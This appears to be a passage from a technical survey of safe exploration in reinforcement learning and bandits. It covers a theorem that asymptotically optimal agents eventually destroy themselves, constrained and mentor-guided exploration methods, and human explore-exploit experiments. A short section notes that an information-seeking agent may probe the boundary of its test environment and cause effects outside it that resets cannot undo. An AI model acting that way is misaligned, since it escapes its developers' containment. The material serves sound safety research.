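The reasoning resembles the up/down proof and is simplest for a plan with a single action. Suppose there is some chance that the agent never takes this action in the situation again after step $T$. Consider a second environment that is identical to the true one, except that taking the action there after step $T$ brings a reward of 1 forever. This environment is also computable, so the agent must be strongly optimal in it. Both environments give the agent the same experience until it takes the action, so the chance that it never does is the same in both. If it never does, the probability that it will take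 the action later must also tend to zero, and No Heaven then keeps the agent's value below 1 by some fixed margin. But each time the situation recurs, the agent could get a value of exactly 1 by taking the action, so the gap doesn't tend to zero, which contradicts strong optimality.

The result extends to longer plans one action at a time. The agent takes the plan's first action in the right situation infinitely often, and having just done so is itself a situation it can recognise. It must therefore take the second action there infinitely often, then the third, and so on.

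The destruction theorem needs one more definition. An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of $k$ steps would bring the event about with probability at least $\varepsilon>0$. If this stops being true, the event has become inaccessible. By the lemma, the agent carries out the plan infinitely often as long as the event is accessible. The probability that $n$ attempts all fail to bring it about is at most

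$$(1-\varepsilon)^n,$$

which tends to zero. With a risk of one in a thousand per attempt, the probability of avoiding the event is 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.7% after 5,000. With probability 1, therefore, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

The event can be the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues leave the definition of destruction open, since the theorem holds for any event. Destruction could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. If destruction becomes inaccessible instead, they call the agent incapacitated, because they argue that anything with much power to act in the real world can also destroy itself. They accept that the word wouldn't suit a chess program, which never had that power. "Incapacitated" also seems too strong for an agent whose defences take longer and longer to dismantle. No plan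 of fixed length could destroy it, so its destruction would be inaccessible, even though the agent might be as capable as ever.

Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents. These agents can make mistakes on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero, so weak optimality doesn't always require them to take opportunities that become rarer over time. They add that their conclusions apply to all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, even without the No Heaven assumption.

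### Does the theorem matter in practice?

The theorem describes an infinite run and does not specify when the agent will be destroyed. Suppose an agent explores with probability $1/t$ on step $t$, and each exploration has a 1% chance of destroying it. The agent will eventually be destroyed with probability 1, but it has an 87% chance of surviving the first million steps, and its chance of survival falls to one half only after nearly $10^{30}$ steps. If it explored on 1% of steps forever, it would almost certainly be destroyed within 100,000 steps. How soon the danger matters depends on how quickly the agent reduces its exploration, which asymptotic optimality barely restricts.

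This weakness affects the guarantee as much as the warning. Eventual good performance is of little use if it takes $10^{30}$ steps, just as eventual destruction is little cause for alarm if it is that far off. Lattimore and Hutter conceded that in practice we usually care about more immediate behaviour. Leike and colleagues would also have preferred guarantees for finite runs, but thought them probably impossible in such general environments without further assumptions.

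A second objection is that the class of environments includes worlds whose laws change without warning at step one million. By the lemma, the agent must keep testing for such changes. A person confident that physics will be the same tomorrow doesn't need to repeat every dangerous experiment, and neither would an agent that could rule out most of the class in advance. Cohen and colleagues reply that a narrower class would make the result easier to dismiss. If the result applied only to environments with a fixed, fully visible set of states, one could expect the problem to disappear as AI systems improved. They want to understand advanced agents in the real world, which doesn't have that structure.

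Their example of realistic uncertainty is the first atomic bomb test. One of the scientists wondered whether the heat would ignite the atmosphere, and the team correctly calculated that it would not. But in another nuclear test nine years later, a reaction that nobody had examined made the explosion more than twice as powerful as predicted. An agent can rule out a disaster only as reliably as it understands the causes, and sometimes the dangerous experiment itself would provide the missing knowledge. This supports caution about particular experiments, but it doesn't show that a sensible agent must consider every computable world, and the theorem relies heavily on that requirement.

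It is also unclear whether asymptotic optimality is a desirable goal. Leike and colleagues had already advised taking it with "a grain of salt". It gives the agent no reason to avoid traps, since an agent in a trap counts as optimal. It also requires the agent to explore traps in case they contain something valuable. Leike and colleagues also saw a tension between discounting, which gives the present more weight, and asymptotic optimality, which ignores everything the agent does in any finite period.

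Cohen and colleagues largely agree, and treat their theorem as a reason to give up this standard when exploration is dangerous. They say that AIXI's decision to stop exploring when the risk is no longer worthwhile "seems like reasonable behavior". Bayes-optimality is the natural alternative, and probably a better aim for an agent with a well-founded prior. But a Bayes-optimal agent with the dogmatic prior may never try anything new, so the problem becomes how to choose the prior. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and aims to do at least as well as the mentor in the long run.

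## Exploring under safety constraints

An agent that can make a permanent mistake has to limit its risk over the whole run, because even a small risk per trial can make disaster almost certain over enough trials. If each exploratory trial has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the probability of at least one disaster is 9.5% over 100 trials, 63% over 1,000 and more than 99.99% over 10,000.

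### How risk adds up

If an agent acts forever and its trials carry independent risks of disaster $p_1, p_2, \dots$, all below 1, it has some chance of never causing a disaster only if the risks have a finite sum. If the risk on trial $t$ is 0.1% divided by $t^2$, the risks add up to about 0.16%. If it is 0.1% divided by $t$, the total slowly grows without limit. To keep some chance of never causing a disaster, the agent can take an action with a fixed nonzero risk only a finite number of times. To keep its total risk below 1%, it can take an action with a 0.1% risk at most ten times.

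Efficient exploration in ordinary bandits breaks this rule because it never stops. At the Lai–Robbins rate, an agent with two arms whose means are 0.9 and 0.6 plays the worse one about 44 times in a million trials. If each of those plays had a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over the million trials would be 4.3%. With a 5% chance per play, it would be 90%.

These figures assume that the risk on each trial is independent of earlier trials. If the agent is instead unsure how dangerous an action is, surviving it is evidence that the action is safe. The table compares three situations in which the first try has the same 0.1% risk. In the middle column, the action has a fixed but unknown risk, and the agent's prior over that risk is a Beta distribution with mean 0.001.

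| Exploratory trials | Known risk of 0.1% each time | Unknown risk, 0.1% on average | 0.1% chance that the action is always fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 91% | 0.1% |

If an action is either always fatal or always harmless, one try reveals which, and an agent that survives can safely repeat it forever. If the agent is sure that every try carries some risk, the cumulative risk of death gradually approaches 100% as it repeats the action. The agent therefore can't determine how often it can explore from the risk of a single try.

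### Why a short run is not safer

Risk has less time to accumulate in a short run, but the agent also has less future reward to lose. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.6 on every step and can take a shortcut once. The shortcut gives 1 extra reward but has a 5% chance of ending all later reward. With $n$ steps left, the expected loss is $0.05\times0.6\,n=0.03\,n$, so the shortcut is worth taking only when 33 or fewer steps remain.

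If the shortcut is available on every step, an agent with a long known horizon avoids it until the last 20 steps and then takes it every time. The probability of a disaster in those 20 steps is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. On the final step the agent has no later steps to lose, so it would take the shortcut even if disaster were certain.

Discounting has a similar effect even in an endless run. An agent with a discount factor below about 0.971 takes the shortcut on every step, so it is certain to cause a disaster eventually. Its effective horizon is too short for the lost reward to outweigh the extra 1 from the shortcut.

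An agent that only maximises reward counts a disaster as the loss of its own later reward. It ignores harm to other people, or harm that lasts beyond the horizon, unless the designer includes it in the reward. A penalty for causing a disaster can help, but it has to be large enough to offset the gain from risking one. A penalty of 20 just cancels the gain from the shortcut on the final step, while a shortcut that gave 10 extra reward would require a penalty of 200. A constraint instead limits the harm itself, however much reward the agent could get by exceeding the limit. It must apply while the agent is still learning, and the agent must be able to check it before acting, since it can't find out which actions are disastrous by trying them.

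### Staying above a baseline

The mildest constraint limits how much reward the agent may lose while it learns. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. The agent has a default arm with mean $\mu_0$, and on every trial $t$ it must satisfy

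$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{A_s}\ge(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t,$$

where $A_s$ is the arm it chose on trial $s$ and $\alpha$ is the share it may lose. The difference between the two sides is its budget. Each play of the default arm adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to the budget, and the agent can spend what it has saved on exploration.

Suppose machine A, which pays 0.6 on average, is the default and the floor is 90%. The agent knows nothing about machine B, so it has to allow for the possibility that B never pays. It can first try B on round $t$ only if

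$$0.6\,(t-1)\ge0.54\,t,$$

which means waiting until round 10. In a run of four trials, where trying B is optimal under a uniform prior, the floor rules it out completely. In a run of ten, the agent can try B only on the last trial, when it can no longer use the result.

The agent waits this long largely because it does not rely on a prior. If it valued B at its prior mean of 0.5, it could try B on round 2, but its safety would then depend on the prior being right.

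Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, finds the arm that UCB would choose and calculates a lower bound on the budget after playing it. If the bound is at least zero, the agent plays that arm, and otherwise it plays the default. The agent widens its confidence intervals so that the probability of an error after $s$ tries of an arm is of order $\delta/s^3$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so a single failure probability $\delta$ can cover every round of a run of any length, and the agent doesn't need to know the horizon.

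This guarantee makes early learning slow. With a failure probability of 5% and the simplest intervals that Wu and colleagues suggest, B's lower bound stays at zero for its first 33 tries, even if its average reward is 0.9 throughout. Until the bound rises, the agent can try B only once every ten rounds, so 34 tries take 340 rounds.

Over many trials, the extra regret matters much less. A simpler method would play the default arm until the budget covered UCB's worst-case loss before starting to learn. This multiplies the regret by about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, or 17 in the example. Conservative UCB only adds a term of order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $K$ is the number of other arms. With four other arms and a million trials, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is about 33,000 for the simpler method, 2,070 for Conservative UCB, and 2,000 for UCB without a floor.

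The allowance can be too small for the agent to learn anything. If $\alpha$ is $1/n$ in a run of $n$ trials, the total allowance is the value of one play of the default arm. With 1,000 trials and a floor of 99.9%, the agent can't try B until the last trial.

If the floor applied only to the total at the end, an agent with ten trials could try B first and play A on the other nine. Wu and colleagues proved that a final floor leads to the same worst-case regret as one that applies throughout, up to a logarithmic factor. Being able to explore early still helped in their simulations, where an algorithm that had to meet only the final floor had very low regret but fell below the floor in early rounds.

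A stricter rule sets a minimum reward for each step separately. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) describes this rule as allowing no free exploration, because an agent cannot use earlier good results to offset a poor one. With machines A and B, the agent could never try B, however long the run. It could learn only if it had intermediate actions, such as a slight change to the default, whose worst plausible reward was still above the minimum.

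*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) extends baseline constraints to learning from preferences. The system shows a user two items, such as two answers from a language model, and learns only which one the user prefers. An item's score is its probability of beating the best available item, so the best possible score is 0.5. The constraint requires the cumulative score of the better item in each pair to stay above a fixed share of the baseline's cumulative score.

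Falling back on the baseline is harder here because comparing the baseline item with itself gives a random result, so the system would stop learning when information was most needed. Deb and colleagues instead pair the baseline with an item whose quality is uncertain. This is safe because only the better item in the pair counts, and the comparison still provides data.

Suppose the baseline always scores 0.4, the floor is 90%, and item utilities are known to differ by at most 2. Each fallback then adds at least 0.04 to the safety budget, and a freely chosen pair uses at most 0.36. The system can therefore choose freely by round 10 at the latest, the same wait as in the two-machine example. It may start sooner, because it learns during the wait. Deb and colleagues prove that, for utilities that depend linearly on an item's features, the constraint holds at all times with high probability and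 the extra regret doesn't grow with the horizon. In their simulations, the unconstrained versions broke the constraint in early rounds in nearly all settings.

A floor set as a share of the baseline also allows regret to grow in proportion to the number of trials, as *Prudent-Banker* (2026) points out. With a 90% floor and a baseline of 0.6 per trial, an agent may be 60 behind the baseline after 1,000 trials and 60,000 behind after a million. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) uses a tighter constraint that lets the expected loss against the baseline grow only logarithmically. *Prudent-Banker* aims for a loss that does not grow at all.

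In a bandit problem, an agent with a fixed allowance generally can't learn well if its baseline is a single arm. The allowance permits only a limited number of tries of other arms, which may be too few to identify a slightly better one, so regret against that arm can grow in proportion to the length of the run. According to *Prudent-Banker*, earlier researchers avoided this by requiring a baseline that chooses every arm with some positive probability. Following such a baseline gives the agent data about every arm.

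When actions change the agent's situation, returning to the baseline may not restore the budget. A delivery robot that explores a new route and ends up far from its depot may earn nothing for many steps, even if it resumes its usual policy at once. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identifies this delay as a main difference from bandits, and notes that an agent can't meet the stricter requirement of never performing worse than the baseline.

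An agent's total reward can also stay above a floor long after a disaster. If an agent has earned 0.6 on each of 10,000 steps and then loses all future reward, its total stays above the 90% floor for another 1,111 steps. The constraint suits losses that the agent can make up later, like the company's lost revenue, but it protects poorly against traps.

### Expanding a set of safe actions

In some problems, such as choosing medical treatments, earlier successes with other patients don't make a harmful result acceptable. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) require every action the agent tries to have an expected reward of at least a threshold $h$. They tested their algorithm, SafeOpt, on film recommendations and on choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries.

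SafeOpt starts with at least one action that is known to be safe, and assumes that similar actions have similar rewards. The expected reward $f$ can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance between actions. If $\ell_t(x)$ is a lower confidence bound on the reward of a safe action $x$, the agent can also treat another action $x'$ as safe when

$$\ell_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h,$$

where $d(x,x')$ is the distance between them. It then identifies the safe actions that might be the best and those that might extend the safe set. From these two groups it picks the action whose reward is most uncertain, updates its estimates and repeats the process.

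For example, suppose a machine has a dial, the safety threshold is 0.5, and the reward changes by at most 0.1 per notch. If setting 2 has a reward of 0.8, every setting up to 5 must be safe. If the agent finds that setting 5 gives 0.7, it can go on to 7. A reward of 0.6 at setting 7 opens up setting 8, but if that gives exactly 0.5, the agent can go no further. Setting 14 may give 0.95, but if setting 9 gives only 0.45, the agent can't establish that anything beyond it is safe. More trials make its estimates more precise, but even an unlimited number won't let it reach setting 14 safely.

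Sui and colleagues therefore compare the agent only with the best action it could safely reach. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent tries only safe actions and eventually comes within any chosen margin of that benchmark. This $\delta$ bounds the risk over the whole run, however many trials it has. A finite horizon limits how much the agent can discover but doesn't change which actions are safe. SafeOpt is designed to find a good action, as in best-arm identification, and doesn't account for reward earned along the way.

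In the two-machine example, the method would never try machine B, because A's record gives no information about B. Safe expansion depends entirely on a known relationship between actions, and an agent that gets this relationship wrong loses its safety guarantee. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, found that this is a serious problem in practice.

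SafeOpt's guarantee requires confidence intervals that contain the whole reward function, with high probability, on every round. The original formula is so conservative that, after 100 trials with $\delta=0.05$, each interval can extend more than 360 standard deviations either side of the estimate. Intervals this wide would rarely show that a new action was safe. Fiedler and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations had replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, usually two standard deviations. The guarantee does not apply to these versions, and simulations by Fiedler and colleagues show that the narrower intervals can miss the true function even in fairly easy problems.

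Better formulas give much narrower intervals, but the intervals still depend on an upper bound on the function's norm, a measure of its complexity. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers currently can't derive this bound from what they normally know about a machine. If their guess is too low, the algorithm can try unsafe actions.

Their alternative, LoSBO, bases safety only on the maximum rate of change and a maximum size for the measurement noise. In the dial example, if the measured reward at setting 2 is 0.8 and the noise is never more than 0.05, the true reward is at least 0.75, so settings up to 4 are safe. The statistical model still helps the agent choose which safe setting to test, but an error in the model can't make it try an unsafe one. If both limits are correct, no trial is unsafe, even in an endless run, but no number of safe trials can prove that they are correct.

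In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the missing norm from data. Their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far and uses the largest of their norms to set a cautious bound. It needs about 660 random functions to keep the chance of setting the bound too low to 1%, with 99% confidence in that figure. With a further 1% allowed for errors in the confidence intervals, the whole run has a 98% probability of being safe.

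The calculation assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. This is a strong assumption because the designers choose how to generate the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues tested the method on robot simulations and a real inverted pendulum, and reported better performance and safety than the state of the art. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) extends this type of method to more general measurement noise, but someone still has to provide the first safe actions.

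### Keeping a way back

SafeOpt treats each trial as separate, so it doesn't cover cases where an action leads the agent to a state it can't leave. Moldovan and Abbeel addressed this problem in 2012. As Sui and colleagues describe it, their method restricts the agent to policies that will, with high probability, let it recover from any state it visits. For example, a robot could enter an unexplored room if it was very likely to be able to get out again.

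The agent therefore needs to know something about how to get back before it starts exploring. Sui and colleagues note that a policy meeting this requirement may not exist, and that the algorithms are far more complex than SafeOpt and lack its guarantee of eventually finding a good solution.

The same return probability is a stricter requirement if it applies to all trips together than if it applies to each trip separately. If an agent has a 99% chance of returning from each trip, and the trips are independent, it has only a 37% chance of returning from all of 100 trips. To keep the total risk at 1%, each trip would need a return probability of about 99.99%. A known end to the run can also limit how far the agent can go. A robot that has 100 steps and must finish at its depot can go at most 50 steps away, if each route takes as long in both directions.

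Being able to return is also an imperfect test of safety. A robot may break something valuable and still get back to where it started. The rule would also keep the agent from going through a one-way door, even if it led somewhere better.

### Limits on expected cost

Constrained Markov decision processes offer a more flexible way to represent harm. A Markov decision process is an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version gives the agent a cost signal as well as a reward, and the agent maximises its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit $c$:

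$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t\right]\le c.$$

Let $c_t$ be 1 if a disaster happens on trial $t$ and 0 otherwise. If at most one disaster can happen, the expected total cost is the probability of a disaster during the run.

In the shortcut example, suppose the agent has 100 steps and may cause a disaster with probability at most 10%. It can take the shortcut twice and stay within the limit, since the total risk is 9.75%. It should do so on the last two steps, when it has the least future reward to lose. The constraint greatly reduces the 64% risk that the agent would otherwise take, but the agent still has an incentive to take risks at the end.

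A limit on expected risk can also allow a large risk on some runs. If the limit were 1% and the shortcut were available only once, the agent could take it with probability 0.2. One run in five would then have a 5% risk and the others none. This may be acceptable to a designer with many similar machines, but less acceptable to a designer with only one.

In endless problems, designers often discount costs as well as rewards, which can make the safety constraint ineffective. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that takes a 0.1% risk of disaster at every step has an expected discounted cost of less than 0.1. It satisfies a limit of 0.1, although its probability of disaster is 63% after 1,000 steps and approaches 100% over time. A limit on the long-run average cost is even weaker, because a single disaster has no effect on the average over an endless run. To limit the probability of ever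 causing a disaster, the designer has to count costs without discounting.

The formula describes a policy for an environment whose costs are known, but an agent that is still learning may not know which actions are costly. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2016 that, as far as they knew, earlier work on reinforcement learning had used such limits only to decide which policies were acceptable, and had not required the agent to respect them while learning. According to *Prudent-Banker*, when the environment can change in hostile ways, an agent in a constrained process often can't keep its total loss against a safe baseline constant.

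### Leaving exploration to a mentor

A mentor can provide information that the agent can't safely collect itself. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that never explores on its own. It starts with a prior over computable environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. On most steps, it chooses the action with the highest expected discounted reward under its current beliefs. On the others, it lets the mentor choose the action and observes the result.

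The probability of asking the mentor depends on how much Mentee expects to learn about the environment or the mentor's behavior from following the mentor for various numbers of steps. As with Inq, the probability of exploring tends to zero if the effective horizon stays bounded. The proof does not bound the total number of requests, so in an endless run Mentee may keep asking for help at longer and longer intervals.

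Cohen and colleagues also prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. Write $V_\mu^M$ for Mentee's value in the true environment $\mu$ and $V_\mu^h$ for the mentor's. With probability 1,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left[V_\mu^M(h_{<t})-V_\mu^h(h_{<t})\right]\ge0.$$

This aim is more modest than asymptotic optimality and doesn't require the agent to try everything. Mentee has to learn only what happens when it follows the mentor or its own best plan. It can still surpass the mentor by combining what it has seen into a better plan.

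The mentor doesn't have to be an expert at earning reward, but it must be trusted not to cause a disaster. Its actual policy must also be among those that Mentee considers possible. Even with a perfectly safe mentor, Mentee may cause a disaster when it acts on its own beliefs, because it can generalise badly from what it has seen. Cohen and colleagues state that only its exploration is safe. The formula doesn't rule out such a disaster, because it measures Mentee's performance only from its present position, as asymptotic optimality does.

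An experiment tested an approximate version of Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid. Reward dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 on every later step, so a route through four unexplored cells had a 59% chance of containing at least one trap. The mentor had the locations of the traps and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

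Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and its own mentor. It asked the mentor to choose on 6.7% of steps (±2.5 percentage points). The three agents without a mentor kept exploring until they fell into traps. Occasional help from a safe but unskilled mentor can therefore be enough, but the comparison favours Mentee because the mentor had exactly the information that the other agents lacked. It also doesn't show how Mentee would do with a mentor that sometimes made mistakes.

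Another approach is to let the agent act and have the mentor block anything dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the mentor can recognise danger in time, because it interferes less with the agent, but they doubt that the mentor will always be able to. An experienced person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and still not be able to recognise the danger when an agent proposes it. Mentee needs a mentor who behaves safely, while a mentor with a veto must also judge behaviour that nobody has tried.

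Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning uses a stricter rule. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the agent takes an action in a given state only if it has already seen the mentor take that action there. If the mentor always has a positive probability of choosing the best action, and the environment has a finite number of fully visible states, the agent's total regret is finite.

For example, if the mentor chooses the best action 10% of the time, the agent will see it after an average of ten demonstrations in that state. With 100 states, that makes about 1,000 demonstrations, whether the run lasts 10,000 steps or forever. The agent still has to work out which of the demonstrated actions is best. The rule also relies heavily on the mentor, because if the mentor takes a dangerous action even once, that action becomes available to the agent. Mentee can't use the same rule in general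 environments, where the agent may never be in exactly the same situation twice.

Kosoy's "expanding safety envelope" needs someone to provide safety information in advance, but no mentor during the run. Every hypothesis about the environment includes a list of actions that are safe if the hypothesis is true, meaning that they don't reduce the reward the agent can obtain in the long run. The agent starts with the actions listed under every hypothesis it considers possible. As the results rule out some hypotheses, other actions may turn out to be safe under all the remaining ones, and the agent then adds these and continues.

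Suppose an agent has two hypotheses about a bridge, that it is sound and that it will collapse. If the agent can inspect the bridge from the bank, it can rule out one hypothesis without risk. If the only test is to cross, the envelope never grows to include the bridge. As with SafeOpt, whether the agent can reach a good policy depends on what it can learn from safe actions. The approach explores freely when a mistake would do little harm and assumes the worst when it would do serious harm. An agent that waits for certainty may have to give up a large reward because of a very improbable danger, so its behaviour isn't generally Bayes-optimal.

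An agent can also ask a mentor for help only in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues list several existing rules for doing this. One has the agent ask when no state it knows is similar to the present one, and another has it ask when it estimates a high probability of getting a reward below some threshold. Under a rule based on similarity, questions can become rare if situations resemble one another, but the mentor would have to make every decision if every situation were entirely new.

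Suppose one number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, and the mentor's answer for one situation is also safe for any other within 0.01 of it. An agent that asks only when its situation is more than 0.01 from every one it has already asked about needs at most 100 answers, even in an endless run. If it takes ten such numbers to describe a situation, the agent can need as many as $10^{20}$ answers, so it may keep asking throughout any realistic run. The method requires a mentor who is available whenever the agent asks and whose answers are safe, and a measure of similarity that doesn't put a harmless situation close to a fatal one.

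### What a reset leaves unchanged

Most of these difficulties disappear if every mistake is reversible. In reinforcement learning, developers often train an agent in episodes and restore the environment after each one. An agent that drives a simulated car off a cliff loses the rest of that episode, but the next one starts with an intact car. Even random exploration is harmless if nothing in the simulation can affect anything outside it, which depends on how the test environment is engineered.

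A reset restores only what the developers have saved. If an agent can send a message, place an order or change a file on another computer, restoring its own environment doesn't reverse the effect. Each episode may be short, but the risk of such effects adds up over training. If the chance per episode is 1 in 100,000, the probability of at least one such effect in a million episodes is above 99.99%. To keep that probability below 1%, the chance per episode would have to be about 1 in 100 million. Running 1,000 copies of the agent in parallel shortens training time but doesn't reduce the number of episodes.

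How an agent explores also affects the risk. Random actions may be unlikely to produce the exact sequence needed to reach something outside the test environment. An agent that looks for information, as Inq does, may have a reason to investigate the environment's boundary because it can't yet predict what will happen there.

Cohen and colleagues compare making exploration safe with raising children. For years, parents try to keep a child's surroundings close to ergodic: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." They hope the child will learn which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to investigate before having to deal with them alone. Resets give an agent similar protection, but by letting it recover from every mistake, they can also teach it to take risks that are unacceptable when mistakes can't be undone.

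When the shortcut is available on every step, the best policy in episodes of 20 steps is to take it every time, for an expected total of 20.5 instead of 12 without it. In a single run of 1,000 steps without resets, the same policy would have an expected total of only 32, compared with 600 for an agent that never took the shortcut.

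## Whether people and language models adjust to the number of trials left

A Bayes-optimal agent gives up less reward for information as fewer trials remain. To test whether people do the same, an experimenter has to vary the number of trials left while keeping what they know about the arms the same. Observing people over a single long run isn't enough, because someone who ignored the number of trials left would also explore less as they learnt which arm was better.

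### One free choice or six

In *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) used the Horizon Task to test whether people adjust to the number of trials left. Participants play many short games, each with two slot machines with unknown average payouts. The computer dictates the first four plays, and the participant then makes one free choice in some games and six in others. Participants have the same amount of information at the first free choice in both kinds of game, so a systematic difference in that choice must come from the number of choices ahead.

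In some games the participant has to play one machine three times and the other only once. Playing the less familiar machine again would double the data on it. This information is useless to someone with one choice left, but it could improve five later choices for someone with six. In the other games the participant has to play each machine twice, so neither offers more information than the other.

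Participants responded to the longer horizon in both situations. They chose the less familiar machine more often, which psychologists call directed exploration. Their choices also became more random, depending less on which machine had paid more so far, which is called random exploration.

The theory recommends only directed exploration. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, point out that after two plays of each machine, the optimal strategy is always to choose the one with the higher average. Participants who chose more randomly when they had six choices left therefore moved away from the optimum. But a well-chosen amount of randomness, as in Thompson sampling, can come close to the optimum with much less computation.

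Directed and random exploration seem to rely on different processes. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* reports that magnetic stimulation of an area at the front of the brain affected only directed exploration. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* reports a similar separation for how people discount delayed rewards.

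### How random the extra choices are

In these experiments, "random" means only that a model failed to predict the choice. If a participant tends to choose the option that most recently gave a high payout, a model based only on average payouts would classify the resulting choices as random, even though the participant was following a rule.

Wang and Wilson tested for hidden rules by giving 65 participants the same games twice, several minutes apart, without telling them. The dictated plays and their payouts were identical. A participant whose choice depended only on what they had seen would choose the same machine both times. If instead they chose the lower-paying machine with an independent probability $p$ each time, their two choices would differ with probability

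$$2p(1-p),$$

which is 32% for $p=0.2$. This prediction has to take account of how hard each choice is. If $p$ is 0 in half the games and 0.4 in the other half, the average is still 0.2, but the choices should differ only 24% of the time. Wang and Wilson therefore worked out the prediction separately for each difference in payouts.

Participants' choices were more consistent than pure chance would produce, but less consistent than if they had followed a fixed rule. Wang and Wilson fitted a model and estimated that at least 14% of the variability was a deterministic response to the payouts. That leaves at most 86% for chance, and possibly less, because some choices may have followed rules based on something else, such as the previous game. The deterministic and random components both grew by about the same proportion when participants had more trials left.

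Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, looked for hidden rules with neural networks. They combined earlier Horizon Task data from 1,392 participants and about 1.27 million trials, and confirmed that both kinds of exploration increase with the horizon. If people follow complicated rules when they have six choices ahead, a flexible network should be able to learn some of them. Its predictions for long games should then improve more than its predictions for short ones. The table gives the share of first free choices that the models predicted correctly, averaged over several types of network:

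| Model | One choice ahead | Six choices ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, all participants pooled | 80.7% | 73.2% |
| Networks, all participants pooled | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Networks that know who is playing | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| Networks, first game only | 82.8% | 75.3% |
| Networks that carry over earlier games | 78.4% | 73.0% |

The gap fell from 8 percentage points to 6 when the player's identity was known, so some of the apparent randomness is a stable difference between people. But the standard model has almost the same gap when fitted to each participant separately. The gap was also present in the first game, before participants could have adapted to the task. This makes genuine randomness more plausible, although the argument relies on ruling out other explanations, and a network can't learn a rule that depends on unrecorded information.

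Luo and colleagues also followed the participants through all six free choices. Their choices became more predictable as fewer remained, as one would expect if people explore less towards the end. The sixth choice was still less predictable than the single choice in a short game, though both have a remaining horizon of one, so participants may not switch fully to exploitation. This comparison is less well controlled than the one on the first choice, because participants have gathered different data by the sixth choice.

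### Counting trials or judging the share that remains

The Horizon Task shows that people respond to the horizon, but not whether they respond by the right amount. *Sources of Suboptimality in a Minimalistic Explore–Exploit Task* (Song, Bnaya and Ma, 2019) used a simpler task whose optimal policy is easy to compute. On each trial, the participant either tries a new option, whose reward comes from a known distribution, or returns to the best option found so far and receives the same reward again. The optimal policy is to explore first and switch to exploitation at most once.

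Suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best so far is $x$, and $n$ trials remain. Exploitation earns $nx$. Trying one new option and then exploiting earns, on average,

$$\frac12+(n-1)\,\frac{1+x^2}{2}.$$

The two are equal when

$$x=\frac{\sqrt n}{\sqrt n+1},$$

and the agent should stop exploring once its best reward is above this threshold. The threshold is 0.5 with one trial left, 0.67 with four, 0.75 with nine and 0.91 with 100.

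The 49 laboratory and 143 online participants also seemed to use a threshold, but theirs fell roughly linearly as the share of trials remaining shrank. The optimal threshold depends only on the number of trials left. With five left, it is 0.69 whether the sequence started with five trials or ten. Someone who judges by the share remaining would set a higher threshold with five of five trials left than with five of ten.

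Song and her co-authors found that a biased or noisy version of the optimal policy fitted the results less well than the share rule did. They also found variation common to all the decisions in a sequence, as if participants were choosier in some sequences than in others. Independent noise on each trial would not produce this pattern.

### A known end and a random end

*Strategies in the multi-armed bandit* (Hudja and Woods, 2025) compared runs of known length with runs that could stop at random after any trial, which is equivalent to geometric discounting. Each of 215 American college students played 30 bandit problems with either two or three success-or-failure arms. For about half the students, every problem lasted exactly 25 trials. For the others, each trial had a 96% chance of being followed by another, so problems also lasted 25 trials on average. The students knew that each arm's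 success probability was equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. They were paid 50 cents for each success in one randomly chosen problem.

Hudja and Woods calculated optimal play by backward induction for the known horizon and from Gittins indices for the random one. They counted a choice as experimentation if the student picked an arm with a lower expected reward than the best available. In rounds 11 to 25, the rates were:

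| Problem | Optimal experimentation | Students' experimentation |
|---|---|---|
| Two arms, known end | 2% | 16% |
| Two arms, random end | 4% | 17% |
| Three arms, known end | 4% | 27% |
| Three arms, random end | 8% | 25% |

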